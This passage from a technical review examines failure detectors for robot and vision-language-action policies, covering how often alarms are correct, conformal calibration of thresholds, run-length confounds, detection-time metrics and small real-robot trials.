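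Ranking treats both halves as equally trustworthy, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. A successful rollout with the highest LLMD score goes to the top of the combined list even if ACC gives it a very low score. The results for π0.5 on individual suites fit this explanation. On the Object suite, where LLMD was much weaker than ACC (0.43 against 0.66), the combination scored only 0.54. On the Goal suite, where they were almost equal (0.78 and 0.77), the combination beat both with 0.79. Seligmann and colleagues note that the ranking method is not strictly optimal, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which half is better.

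On LIBERO-Plus, ACC alone was at least as accurate as the combination on three of the four suites for π0.5 and on all four for X-VLA, so these results give little support to their claim that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from their real-robot tasks. For failures that leave both the features and the plans looking normal, they suggest adding a VLM, which would extend the OR rule to a third signal.

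### How many alarms are real

A detector's true positive and true negative rates do not show how often an alarm is correct. That also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and fails in 100 of them, and FIPER performs as it did in the AND test with the loose threshold:

- It detects 91% of the 100 failures, which gives 91 correct alarms.
- It flags 35% of the 900 successes, which gives 315 false alarms.

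Only 91 of the 406 alarms are real, or 22%. In general, if a share $p$ of runs fail, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+(1-\text{TNR})(1-p)}$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The same detector would be right in 72% of its alarms if the policy failed half the time, and in less than 3% if it failed once in a hundred runs. About 53% of the rollouts in the simulated FIPER tests were failures, so those tests are much kinder to an alarm than a well-trained policy would be. For half of the alarms to be real when 10% of runs fail, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 35% to about 10%.

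The false alarm rate might well be lower in ordinary use, since most of the successes in the simulated tests took place in altered scenes. The absence of an alarm is still informative, because FIPER would raise no alarm in 594 of the 1,000 runs, and only 9 of those (1.5%) would fail, compared with 10% of all runs.

OR with the same thresholds would produce 100 correct alarms and 855 false ones. About 10% of the alarms would be correct, hardly more than if the robot raised one on every run. Römer and colleagues still recommend OR, with the stricter constant threshold, where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

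One way to compare the options is by the number of extra false alarms for each extra failure caught. In this example, switching FIPER from AND to OR catches 9 more failures and adds 540 false alarms, or 60 per extra failure. Adding the VLM to STAC produces 63 false alarms per extra failure if the failures resemble those in the erratic Close Box test, but only 1.3 if they resemble the stalled and drifting runs.

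## Alarm thresholds set from successful runs alone

Successful rollouts are enough to choose a detector threshold that limits false alarms, but measuring how many failures that threshold would miss requires failed rollouts. The usual method for choosing the threshold is conformal prediction, which works with any failure score and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

### Ranking the highest scores

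A successful rollout causes a false alarm if its score passes a constant threshold even once, so only its highest score matters. Suppose four successful rollouts have highest scores of 2, 3, 5 and 7. If a fifth success comes from the same policy under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth. It has a 1 in 5 chance of ranking first, so a threshold of 7 causes a false alarm in at most 20% of new successes.

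In general, someone with $M$ successful rollouts ranks their highest scores and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

Here $\delta$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. A new success can take $M+1$ places in the ranking, and only $M+1-k$ of them lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most

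$$\frac{M+1-k}{M+1} \le \delta$$

With 50 rollouts and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, $51 \times 0.95$ is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 2 in 51, or 3.9%. The 48th smallest score would allow 3 in 51, or 5.9%, which exceeds the target.

The formula uses $M+1$ instead of $M$ to count the new rollout, which an ordinary percentile leaves out. In their main text, Agia and colleagues describe STAC's threshold as the plain $1-\delta$ quantile of the rollouts' final totals, which are also their highest because STAC's total never falls. They state that the false alarm rate is then at most $\delta$. With 50 rollouts, however, the plain 95th percentile is the 48th smallest score, which would limit the false alarm rate to 5.9% rather than 5%. Römer and colleagues include the $M+1$ correction in their appendix, and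 it makes little difference with 50 rollouts but matters more with fewer.

Using the highest score also accounts for how often the detector checks. If a detector had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks, 64% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one false alarm. Scores at neighbouring checks are usually similar, so the actual share would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

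### Too few successful rollouts

With 10 successful rollouts and a 5% false-alarm target, $11 \times 0.95$ is 10.45, which rounds up to 11, so the formula sets the threshold at the 11th smallest of 10 scores. No finite threshold can guarantee the target. The best available threshold is the highest score, which limits false alarms to 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% target needs at least 19 successful rollouts, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

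Real-robot experiments often have too few calibration rollouts for this guarantee. Römer and colleagues had 10 for each of their two real tasks, folding a rope and pushing a chair, and the chair data came from Agia and colleagues. They averaged their results over ten false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, but with 10 rollouts, a finite constant threshold can guarantee only the 10% target. STAC, which had a constant threshold in this comparison, detected an average of 100% of failures in the chair task across the ten targets. An infinite threshold never raises an alarm, so most of STAC's thresholds must have been finite and lacked the stated guarantee.

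Xu and colleagues used a 5% target throughout, but five of the eight thresholds for their real-robot tests rested on only 12 to 18 ranked rollouts. The lowest possible limits with so few rollouts are between 5.3% and 7.7%, so the shortfall is small. A more practical problem is that a single rollout can determine the threshold. With 14 rollouts, the plain percentile is the highest score for any target below about 7%. Varying the target between 1% and 10% had a clear effect in simulation but much less on real robots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small number of rollouts.

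The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. A particular set may, by luck, contain only unusually smooth runs, which makes the threshold too low. If no two scores are equal, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds some value $p$ is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-k} \binom{M}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{M-j}$$

If the alarm threshold is the 49th smallest of 50 scores from successful runs, the false-alarm rate is 3.9% on average, but there is a 28% chance that it is above 5%. If the threshold is the highest of 10 scores, there is an 11% chance that the rate is above 20%.

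### Thresholds that change during a rollout

A score may normally be high in one part of a task and low in another. Suppose the score averages 10 while the robot grasps an object and 3 while it carries the object. A constant threshold of 12 allows for normal grasping scores, but it misses a score of 8 during carrying, which is highly unusual. Lowering the threshold to 5 during carrying would catch it.

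Functional conformal prediction produces a threshold of this kind with the same guarantee. Both Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues adapt a version by Diquigiovanni and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups.
2. Average the scores of the first group at each moment $t$ to get a mean curve $\mu_t$.
3. For each rollout $i$ in the second group, find how far its score $\eta_i(t)$ rises above the mean curve, relative to a width $s_t$, and keep the largest value:

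$$R_i = \max_t \frac{\eta_i(t) - \mu_t}{s_t}$$

4. Rank these values, choose a cut-off $R^*$ as before, and use $\mu_t + R^* s_t$ as the threshold.

The method reduces each curve to a single number, so the ranking argument still applies. If $s_t$ is constant, the threshold stays the same distance above the mean curve. In simulation, Xu and colleagues made $s_t$ larger at moments when the first group's scores varied more. (Their appendix prints the subtraction in step 3 the other way round, which would measure how far a score falls below the mean. Römer and colleagues use the absolute difference.)

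Splitting the rollouts makes the small-sample problem worse, because the limit depends only on the size of the second group. Splitting 50 rollouts evenly leaves 25 in that group, which is enough for a 5% target, but splitting 10 leaves only five, so the best possible limit is 1 in 6, or 17%.

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of threshold by giving STAC a time-varying one. With it, STAC raised alarms earlier in all eight simulated settings. In normal Square rollouts, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. Successful rollouts took 151 steps on average. STAC's constant threshold depends on the totals that successful rollouts reach by the end, so a failing rollout rarely passes it early.

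For STAC, the main benefit of a time-varying threshold was speed, as its effect on accuracy was less consistent. Weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three. After the camera bump, it fell from 0.72 to 0.46 in Transport and from 0.26 to 0.05 in Can, where a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.16.

A time-varying threshold works best when successful rollouts reach each part of the task at about the same time. If the robot in the earlier example takes longer to reach the object, its normal grasping score of 10 may come after the threshold has dropped to 5. Seligmann and colleagues use constant thresholds for VLA-FAIL because they consider time-dependent ones unsuitable for rollouts that differ greatly in length, such as those in their drawer task. There may also be little data for setting the later part of a time-varying threshold, since many successful rollouts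 have finished by then.

For their main FIPER results, Römer and colleagues used a simpler time-varying threshold that has no guarantee. It treats each moment separately, and their appendix defines it as the mean score at that moment plus a multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.64 for a 5% target. It doesn't account for repeated checks, which helps explain why FIPER raised far more false alarms with it than with the two types that have guarantees. Those two also exceeded the average target of 5.5%, but this doesn't contradict their guarantees, which don't cover the altered scenes where most of the successful test rollouts took place.

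### Limits for combined detectors

The rule for combining two detectors also affects the limit on false alarms. If each detector has a limit of 5%, the combined limit under the OR rule is 10%, because the detectors may raise false alarms on different rollouts.

VLA-FAIL uses the OR rule, so calibrating each of its two thresholds at a 5% false-alarm rate guarantees only a 10% limit for the whole detector. To guarantee 5% overall, each threshold would have to be calibrated at 2.5%, which requires at least 39 successful rollouts. Scaling the two scores, taking the larger one at each moment, and calibrating the result as a single score would require only 19, as long as the scaling did not depend on those same rollouts.

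In Sentinel, Agia and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee applies only to STAC. The VLM has no threshold to calibrate, and its false alarms add to STAC's.

With the AND rule, the limit on the false alarm rate stays at 5%, because the two scores cannot both pass their thresholds more often than either one does. Römer and colleagues prove this for FIPER. The result holds whether or not the two scores are related, although their main text links it to the scores being related. If the two scores' false alarms were independent, the actual rate would be 0.25%. A detector that uses the AND rule can therefore often use looser thresholds, which may help explain why FIPER did best with the loose type of threshold.

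### Reusing calibration data and choosing settings afterwards

The guarantee holds strictly only if the rollouts used to set the threshold were not also used to train the detector. Römer and colleagues used the same successful rollouts for both. Training reduces RND-OE's errors on the training rollouts, so its errors on new successes will tend to be larger. For example, if the highest errors are around 1.0 on the training rollouts and 1.5 on equally good new ones, a threshold based on the training rollouts will cause many false alarms.

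Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets should be separate but report that sharing the data worked well. On the real tasks, separating them would have left only a few of the 10 rollouts for calibration. The AND rule also offers some protection. ACE does not train a network and takes only its bin widths from these rollouts, so reusing them should affect its threshold much less. With a type of threshold that carries a guarantee, ACE alone would come close to keeping FIPER's false alarms within the limit.

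FIPER is meant to work without failure data, which makes the choice of its settings harder to defend. Römer and colleagues picked each method's time window and threshold type by its test results, choosing among 150 combinations for a detector with one score. Measuring those results requires failed rollouts, so failures influenced FIPER's settings even though none were used to train it or calculate its thresholds. Someone with only successful rollouts could copy the published settings but could not repeat the selection for a new task.

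### No limit on missed failures

Conformal prediction would give the same guarantee to a useless detector. If the highest score in each rollout were a random number, a threshold at the 49th smallest of 50 scores would still limit false alarms to 3.9% on average, but it would also catch only 3.9% of failures. Römer and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only recognizing successes, and that a similar guarantee for failures would require failure data. Seligmann and colleagues write that neither VLA-FAIL nor the detectors they compare it with can give formal safety guarantees.

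Detectors trained on failures usually don't limit missed failures either. In a comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues, STAC, SAFE, ActProbe and FailureSpot all limit false alarms, but none limits missed failures. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, limits both using Learn-then-Test, a method that checks possible thresholds against labelled rollouts and keeps only those with strong statistical evidence that both rates meet their targets. If several thresholds pass, VLA-TuG uses the one that catches the most failures before they happen.

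This kind of guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence for the particular calibration set used, so it is stronger than one that holds only on average over many sets, but it needs more data. In the simplest case, with one candidate threshold and no false alarms in the calibration set, it takes 59 successful rollouts to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. It takes 14 failed rollouts, all caught in time, to be 95% confident that the detector catches at least 80% of failures in time.

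Limits on both the false alarm rate and the detection rate let us estimate how often an alarm will be correct. If at most 5% of successful runs and at least 80% of failed runs trigger an alarm, and the policy fails in 10% of runs, at least 64% of alarms are correct. A limit on false alarms alone is not enough for this estimate, since the detector might catch no failures at all.

### When conditions change

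The ranking argument holds only if new successful rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. Suppose each successful rollout's highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, so that a threshold of 9.5 flags 5% of successful rollouts. If new lighting raises every score by 3 without making the policy fail more often, the same threshold flags 35% of them. Collecting more calibration rollouts under the old lighting would not lower that rate.

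A change in test conditions affects some scores more than others. In the Close Box test, unfamiliar boxes barely changed STAC's false alarm rate, but they made the embedding distance flag every successful run.

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a threshold still works after conditions change. In simulation, they calibrated thresholds on 747 to 989 successful rollouts per task under normal conditions and report that these still worked well after the camera bump. On real robots, they calibrated on far fewer rollouts and changed how the task started, for example by crumpling a towel or using one of an unfamiliar colour. Most scores did worse there with thresholds from familiar conditions, and the true negative rate was sometimes close to zero, meaning the detector flagged almost every success.

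Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the real policies, which they found more sensitive to these changes than the simulated policies were to the camera bump. They also observed that successful runs in the new settings were often slow or jittery, and suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable if the robot must work smoothly as well as finish the task, but it changes the definition of failure. For someone who only needs the task done, a robot that stops during almost every successful run is of little use.

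Xu and colleagues recalibrate with successful rollouts from the new setting. They set three thresholds this way for unfamiliar starts, using 17 to 20 successes for each. One of the policies succeeded in only about half of its attempts with the unfamiliar towel, so collecting 20 successes would take about 40 attempts and produce about 20 failures. Those failures could help train a supervised detector, which removes much of the advantage of not needing failure data. They also suggest adjusting the false alarm target while the robot is running, but leave this to future work.

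Another approach is to include likely changes in the calibration data from the start, as SAFE-CAST does according to Zhu and colleagues. With ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee then covers only the false alarm rate averaged over the mixture. For example, if half of the successful rollouts have a familiar camera position and a false alarm rate of 1%, and the other half have a moved camera and a rate of 9%, the overall rate is 5%. A robot that always works with the moved camera would still have a rate of 9%. The guarantee does not cover changes missing from the calibration data.

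Learn-then-Test also assumes that new rollouts resemble the calibration data, so the detector from Podolinsky and colleagues sometimes exceeded its false-alarm target on unseen tasks. It still met the target far more often than competing detectors did, possibly because requiring high confidence makes the threshold more cautious, which leaves some room for scores to rise without triggering an alarm.

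## Whether the alarm comes early enough

Suppose a robot grips a cup off-centre after 8 seconds, and the cup slips out at 12 seconds. Successful rollouts of this task end within 20 seconds, and the time limit is 30 seconds. An alarm at 9 seconds predicts the failure while someone can still save the cup. An alarm at 13 seconds detects the failure just after it happens. An alarm at 21 seconds may show only that the run has lasted longer than successful rollouts do, which a simple timer could also detect.

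All three alarms count equally towards the true positive rate because the rollout fails and each alarm comes before the time limit. To judge whether a detector gives useful warning, we also need to know what triggered its alarm and how much time was left.

### Run length as a hidden signal

Many experiments stop a rollout as soon as it succeeds but let a failing one run to the time limit. A detector can then separate the two by length alone. Suppose successful rollouts last 60 steps, failed ones last 100, and the detector adds up a score that equals 1 at every step. The total reaches 60 in every success and 100 in every failure, so a threshold of 60 catches every failure at step 61 with no false alarms. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC are both 1, although the score contains no information about what the robot is doing.

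An alarm based on a running total, such as STAC's, can come very late. In the normal Square rollouts of Xu and colleagues, STAC with a constant threshold first raised an alarm, on average, after more than twice the length of an average successful rollout, so a timer set to twice that length would have warned earlier.

SAFE-MLP also adds up its scores, so its whole-rollout ROC-AUC could have the same problem. If its network gave every step a score of 0.1, the scores in the example would total 6 for successes and 10 for failures. On LIBERO, *SAFE* prevents this by cutting all rollouts of a task to the same length. The test then partly measures prediction, because some failures may not have begun by the cut.

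Even a detector that doesn't sum its scores can get a higher ROC-AUC when failed rollouts run longer than successful ones, because a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high score. If the scores are independent noise, the highest of 100 scores from a failure exceeds the highest of 60 from a success with probability 100/160, so the ROC-AUC is 0.63 instead of 0.5.

ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input, and in the example any rollout still running after 60% of the time limit would be a failure, so the time alone would be enough to identify it. Huang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by scoring only the first quarter of each rollout, when few successful rollouts are likely to have finished.

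On real robots, Seligmann and colleagues let every rollout continue to the time limit, even after the robot succeeded. They argue that a deployed robot usually has no reliable signal that it has succeeded, so a detector should not benefit from one in a test. Their policies learn to return to a home position and stay there after finishing a task.

This makes all rollouts equally long, but it may not remove the advantage completely. Suppose a score is 1 while the robot moves and 0 while it rests. The score's running total still ends at 60 for a success and 100 for a failure. A robot that is still moving late in the run has probably not finished, and a detector could flag it for that reason without recognising what went wrong.

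### Sliding windows and running totals

A sliding window limits the effect of run length by adding up only the most recent scores. With a window of $w$ predictions, the total after prediction $j$ is

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=\max(0,\,j-w+1)}^{j} s_i$$

In the example with a constant score of 1, a ten-step window gives a total of 10 for both successes and failures, so the detector can no longer distinguish them.

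Römer and colleagues compared sliding windows with running totals, using the same type of constant threshold for both. Running totals sometimes improved accuracy but made detection much slower. Running totals did much better on tasks where failed rollouts lasted far longer than successful ones, so the researchers concluded that they detect failures mainly by their length.

They also tested the opposite extreme, a detector that uses only the latest score. It raised alarms slightly earlier but flagged most successful rollouts, because a single unusual moment could trigger it. Römer and colleagues describe summing over recent predictions as crucial, but their own settings suggest that it doesn't help every method. When they chose the best window for each method, RND-OE alone did best with a window of one prediction, which means no summing, while STAC did best with 15 predictions and ACE with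 45.

A window of 45 predictions is longer than any Push-T or chair-pushing rollout in these experiments, so ACE's score was a running total on those tasks after all. Its time-varying threshold probably protected it from the worst effects of run length, because it compares a total with those of successful rollouts at the same step. At step 40 of the example, successes and failures both have a total of 40, so neither stands out.

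However, this comparison is no longer possible once all the successful rollouts have ended. If the detector in the example keeps its last threshold of 60, it raises the alarm at step 61, the same step as with the constant threshold.

### Timestep-wise accuracy

Römer and colleagues propose timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit for later alarms. If $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in a correctly flagged failure, $T$ is the time limit, and there are $P$ failures and $N$ successes, the balanced version is

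$$\text{TWA} = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_i\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T}\right)+\frac{\text{successes without an alarm}}{N}\right)$$

A missed failure adds nothing to the sum. In the chair-pushing task, FIPER detected every failure, with the first alarm coming after 27% of the allowed time on average, and raised no alarm in 93% of successes. Its TWA was (0.73 + 0.93)/2 = 0.83.

A detector would score 0.5 if it never raised an alarm, if it always raised one immediately, or if it classified every rollout correctly but only at the last moment. FIPER averaged 0.65 over the five tasks, compared with 0.63 for ACE, 0.60 for logpZO and 0.59 for RND-OE.

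STAC and PCA-kmeans both averaged 0.57 on TWA. STAC raised few false alarms but took 42% of the allowed time to warn. PCA-kmeans took only 9% but also flagged most successful runs. The scores match because delaying every correct alarm by 10% of the time limit lowers TWA as much as flagging another 10% of successful runs. Someone whose robot works near people may want to weight delays and false alarms differently from someone whose staff must check every alarm.

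TWA also does not correct for run length. The useless running total in the earlier example, with its alarm at step 61 of 100, would score (0.39 + 1)/2, or about 0.70. This shows that a good TWA can come from run length alone. It doesn't show that the running total is better than FIPER, because the example is simpler than any real task.

### The area under the penalised detection time curve

TWA depends on the chosen threshold. To avoid this, Seligmann and colleagues use the area under the penalised detection time curve (AUCPDT), the detection-time measure in their VLA-FAIL results. Penalised detection time is the time of the first alarm in a failed rollout divided by the time limit, or 1 if the detector misses the failure. They compute its average and the detector's precision at every possible threshold. They then discard any threshold if another is at least as good on both measures and better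 on one.

In a small invented example, two rollouts fail and two succeed:

| Threshold | Alarms in failed rollouts | Successes flagged | Precision | Average penalised time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.2 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.4 and missed | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The area starts at a precision equal to the failure rate, here 0.5, because a detector that flags everything immediately already achieves that. Each further step in precision is multiplied by the detection time needed to reach it:

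$$\text{AUCPDT} = (0.67-0.50)\times0.25+(1.00-0.67)\times0.70 \approx 0.28$$

With X-VLA on the Cups task, where a robot stacks cups, STAC and ACC had almost the same area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.98 and 0.97. But ACC warned much earlier, with an AUCPDT of 0.28 compared with 0.42 for STAC (lower is better).

AUCPDT values from different tasks are hard to compare, because a useless detector's score equals the policy's success rate. Dividing AUCPDT by the success rate gives the average penalised detection time over all the precision levels. X-VLA succeeded in 21% of rollouts when stacking T-shaped blocks and in 71% when putting blocks in a drawer. VLA-FAIL scored 0.08 on stacking and 0.22 on the drawer task, so its average penalised detection times were 0.38 and 0.31. It therefore warned slightly earlier in the drawer task, despite the higher AUCPDT there.

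The same correction reduces the apparent difference between the two VLAs on LIBERO-Plus. VLA-FAIL's average rises from 0.18 to about 0.28 for X-VLA and from 0.47 to about 0.56 for π0.5. The detector still warned much earlier for X-VLA, but part of the original difference arose because π0.5 succeeded more often.

### When the failure begins

Neither metric uses the time when the failure began. An alarm after 40% of the allowed time is a prediction if the cup falls at 50%, but a late detection if it fell at 10%. The lead time is the start of the failure minus the time of the alarm, so a negative lead time means the alarm came too late to prevent the failure. In the opening example, the alarm at 9 seconds has a lead time of 3 seconds, and the one at 13 seconds has a lead time of −1 second.

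A single policy's failures can begin at different points in a rollout. In the Square task, Xu and colleagues saw the nut slip out of the gripper early in some rollouts and late in others, and sometimes the robot never picked it up. Researchers therefore need to mark when each failure began before they can convert an average detection time into an average lead time.

Some researchers have marked this moment. Ma and colleagues labeled steps for FailureSpot, which lets them judge a detector step by step. Podolinsky and colleagues count the failures that VLA-TuG catches in advance, but this count does not show whether a warning came one step or several seconds before the failure.

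Seligmann and colleagues object that marking the start of a failure takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a policy can retry. If a robot misses a cup three times before time runs out, the failure could have begun at the first miss or at the last one, after which too little time remained to try again. Marking recoveries as well, as Ma and colleagues do, partly answers this objection, but a robot that keeps retrying may still have no single moment at which success becomes impossible.

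Any detector is also limited in how early it can predict some failures. In the rope-folding task, Römer and colleagues moved the rope in some rollouts and twisted it around its own axis in others. The move is visible in the first image, but a twisted rope looks normal until the robot puts down one end and the rope springs back. An alarm before then could not have been a response to the twist.

An early alarm in a failed rollout can also be a false alarm. It counts as an early prediction even if the robot later fails for an unrelated reason. FIPER flagged 35% of successes, and the same triggers probably set off some alarms in failures too. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay the warning. With the strict time-varying threshold, FIPER's false alarm rate fell to 16%, and its average first alarm moved from 30% to 47% of the allowed time. Römer and colleagues describe thresholds that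 guarantee a limit on false alarms as better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

Reporting detection times as a share of the time limit can also make alarms look earlier than they are. The table converts FIPER's average first-alarm times into numbers of predictions and compares them with the average length of all rollouts.

| Task | Time limit | Average rollout | First alarm | Share of limit | Share of average rollout |
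|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 75 | 47 | 24 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Stacking | 120 | 79 | 34 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Push-T | 38 | 31 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Rope folding | 70 | 55 | 23 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Chair pushing | 22 | 8 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

In the chair task, an alarm after 27% of the allowed time comes about three quarters of the way through an average rollout. Many of the failed rollouts must have ended well before the limit, because if a third of rollouts had failed and all of those had run to the limit of 22 predictions, the successes would have averaged an implausibly short one prediction or so each. The time between the alarm and the limit therefore overstates how much warning the alarm gave.

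### What the warning time must cover

An alarm can prevent a failure only if the lead time covers every delay between the first sign of trouble and the response. The detector usually has to wait for the next prediction and compute a score, the score has to cross a threshold, and then the robot has to stop or a person has to take over.

Suppose a robot makes a prediction every second, computing the score takes 0.1 seconds, and braking takes 0.4 seconds. If a warning sign appears just after a prediction and the first suspicious score triggers the alarm, the robot stops 1.5 seconds after the sign appears. If the robot instead keeps moving while a person spends 5 seconds understanding the scene and taking control, the person has control after 6.1 seconds.

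Smoothing can add more delay than either computing or braking. ACC's smoothed score passes 0.5 only after seven reversals in a row, which would take about seven seconds in this example. Seligmann and colleagues show a rollout in which LLMD, which uses no smoothing, raised the alarm while ACC's score was still rising.

If stopping is safe, the robot can stop first and then call a person, which removes most of the time pressure. A robot can usually pause above a table without harm, but if it stops while pouring hot water, the water may keep flowing. In such cases the alarm has to come early enough for the robot to end the movement safely, for example by tilting the kettle back.

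An alarm that comes after a mistake can still be useful if the mistake is easy to undo. If a robot puts a block in the wrong place 10 seconds into a 30-second run, an alarm at 12 seconds saves 18 seconds of pointless movement. AUCPDT reflects this benefit because it measures how long before the time limit the alarm comes.

How much accuracy to give up for an earlier warning therefore depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Römer and colleagues suggest that more false alarms may be acceptable in surgical assistance or in assembly work alongside people, where a fast response matters most. For warehouses, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every false alarm, they suggest a longer window, which gives a later but more reliable warning.

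## Results and running costs on real robots

Researchers can run a policy thousands of times in simulation with little effort, but on a real robot someone usually has to reset the scene after every attempt. Real-robot trials are therefore much smaller than most simulated ones. The table gives the main results.

| Detector | Real tasks | Failures used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | pushing a chair | none | 10 of 10 failures detected, 1 false alarm in 10 successes |
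| FAIL-Detect | folding a towel, cleaning up a spill | none | some scores flagged nearly every success after unfamiliar starts |
| FIPER | folding a rope, pushing a chair | none | balanced accuracy of 0.85 and 0.96 |
| VFD | three tasks with unfamiliar background objects | none | balanced accuracy of 0.73 |
| VLA-FAIL | six tabletop tasks | none | average balanced accuracy of 0.90 with X-VLA and 0.78 with π0.5 |
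| FoMo-FD | two surgical tasks | none | 95.6% of failures detected and 2.5% of successes flagged, including two simulated tasks |
| AHA | seven tasks | simulated failures | 64% of yes-or-no answers correct |

These figures cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the tasks, policies and metrics differ. For the chair task, Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on rollouts recorded by Agia and colleagues, so FIPER's 0.96 does not come from an independent trial. Sentinel's balanced accuracy on the same task was 0.95, and a single false alarm would change that score by more than the 0.01 difference.

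A detector's settings can matter as much as the choice of detector, even on the same task. STAC detected 8 of 10 chair failures in the evaluation by Agia and colleagues, but every chair failure in the evaluation by Römer and colleagues, who set its threshold differently.

*SAFE* required far more real failures than the detectors in the table. Collecting its 390 successful and 390 failed rollouts would take 13 hours at one minute each, including the reset.

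### What twenty rollouts can show

For the chair task, Agia and colleagues used a robot arm on a wheeled base, with one fixed camera. They trained the diffusion policy on only 15 videos of people pushing the chair. They set STAC's threshold using 10 successful rollouts and tested each detector on 10 successes and 10 failures.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
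| Variance of sampled actions | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Distance to the nearest new plan | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9.5 s |
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o, given video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (STAC or GPT-4o) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With so few rollouts, the true rates could be quite different. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ rollouts:

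$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

STAC detected 8 of 10 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94% for its true detection rate. The variance score detected 6 of 10, with an interval of 31% to 83%, so the trial is too small to show which is better. Sentinel detected every failure, but its interval still extends down to 72%. If STAC had detected 80 of 100 failures, its interval would have been 71% to 87%.

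The trial is also only weak evidence that STAC and the VLM detect different failures. STAC missed two failures and GPT-4o missed a different one, but this could easily be chance, since STAC had an 80% chance of catching a randomly chosen failure. The main evidence for combining them comes from the larger simulated tests.

Agia and colleagues also varied how many actions the policy predicted at a time. STAC detected 10 failures with chunks of 8 actions and 8 with chunks of 12 or 16. A difference of two rollouts is weak evidence that shorter chunks work better, and in the simulated Close Box task the longest chunks did best.

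GPT-4o performed better here than in simulation, a result that deserves a larger test. Agia and colleagues suggest that real images may be closer to VLMs' training data. If so, VLM judges perform better than tests in simulation indicate. The prompt's hint about the chair rotating could also explain some of the improvement.

### Twelve combinations of task and policy

Seligmann and colleagues provide the broadest real-robot comparison. They fine-tuned X-VLA and π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks:

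- **Blocks:** stack one small wooden block on another
- **Drawer:** open a drawer, put all the red cubes in it and close it
- **Cups:** put any of five cups into a larger one
- **Kitchen:** move a carrot from a pan to a pot, replace the lid and put the pan in the sink
- **Stack T:** stand one T-shaped object upright and place another on top
- **Mixer:** put the cup named in the instruction into a toy mixer and close it

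The paper describes the test as roughly 80 rollouts per task and policy, but the actual numbers range from 62 to 235. Some rollouts started with unfamiliar positions, colours or extra objects, but the task was always possible. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the six tasks, with the lowest and highest task scores in brackets. Random guessing would score roughly the failure rate.

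| Detector | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.53 (0.29–0.79) | 0.43 (0.28–0.68) |
| ACC | 0.95 (0.83–1.00) | 0.83 (0.60–0.99) |
| VLA-FAIL (ACC or LLMD) | 0.94 (0.86–1.00) | 0.77 (0.63–0.96) |
| Diff-DAgger | 0.93 (0.84–0.98) | 0.71 (0.51–0.92) |
| LLMD | 0.91 (0.78–1.00) | 0.72 (0.58–0.95) |
| ACE | 0.91 (0.82–0.98) | 0.67 (0.31–0.95) |
| STAC | 0.48 (0.18–0.98) | 0.78 (0.61–0.92) |

On average, ACC alone was slightly better than the combination of ACC and LLMD with X-VLA and clearly better with π0.5, so these averages do not support the claim that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The combination beat ACC in Drawer with both policies, and slightly in Cups and Stack T with π0.5. But in Kitchen with π0.5, adding LLMD lowered the area from 0.99 to 0.74.

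All the detectors except STAC did worse with π0.5 than with X-VLA. The VLA itself may not be the cause, because the public version of π0.5 accepts only two camera images, while X-VLA received three.

RAPT, a simple detector that doesn't use images, also did fairly well. It was designed for humanoid robots, and it learns to predict the robot's own position and movement and raises an alarm when the prediction is wrong. On the four tasks where Seligmann and colleagues tested it, its area averaged 0.85 with X-VLA and 0.76 with π0.5, compared with 0.97 and 0.79 for VLA-FAIL. RAPT beat VLA-FAIL in Drawer, but with X-VLA in Kitchen it scored only 0.52, compared with 1.00 for VLA-FAIL.

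The confidence intervals in Seligmann and colleagues' paper are often only 0.01 or 0.02 wide, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They repeated each evaluation with three random seeds on the same rollouts, so the intervals reflect the detector's randomness but not the small number of rollouts. ACC has no randomness, so its interval has zero width even on a task with 62 rollouts.

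### Why STAC's results vary so much

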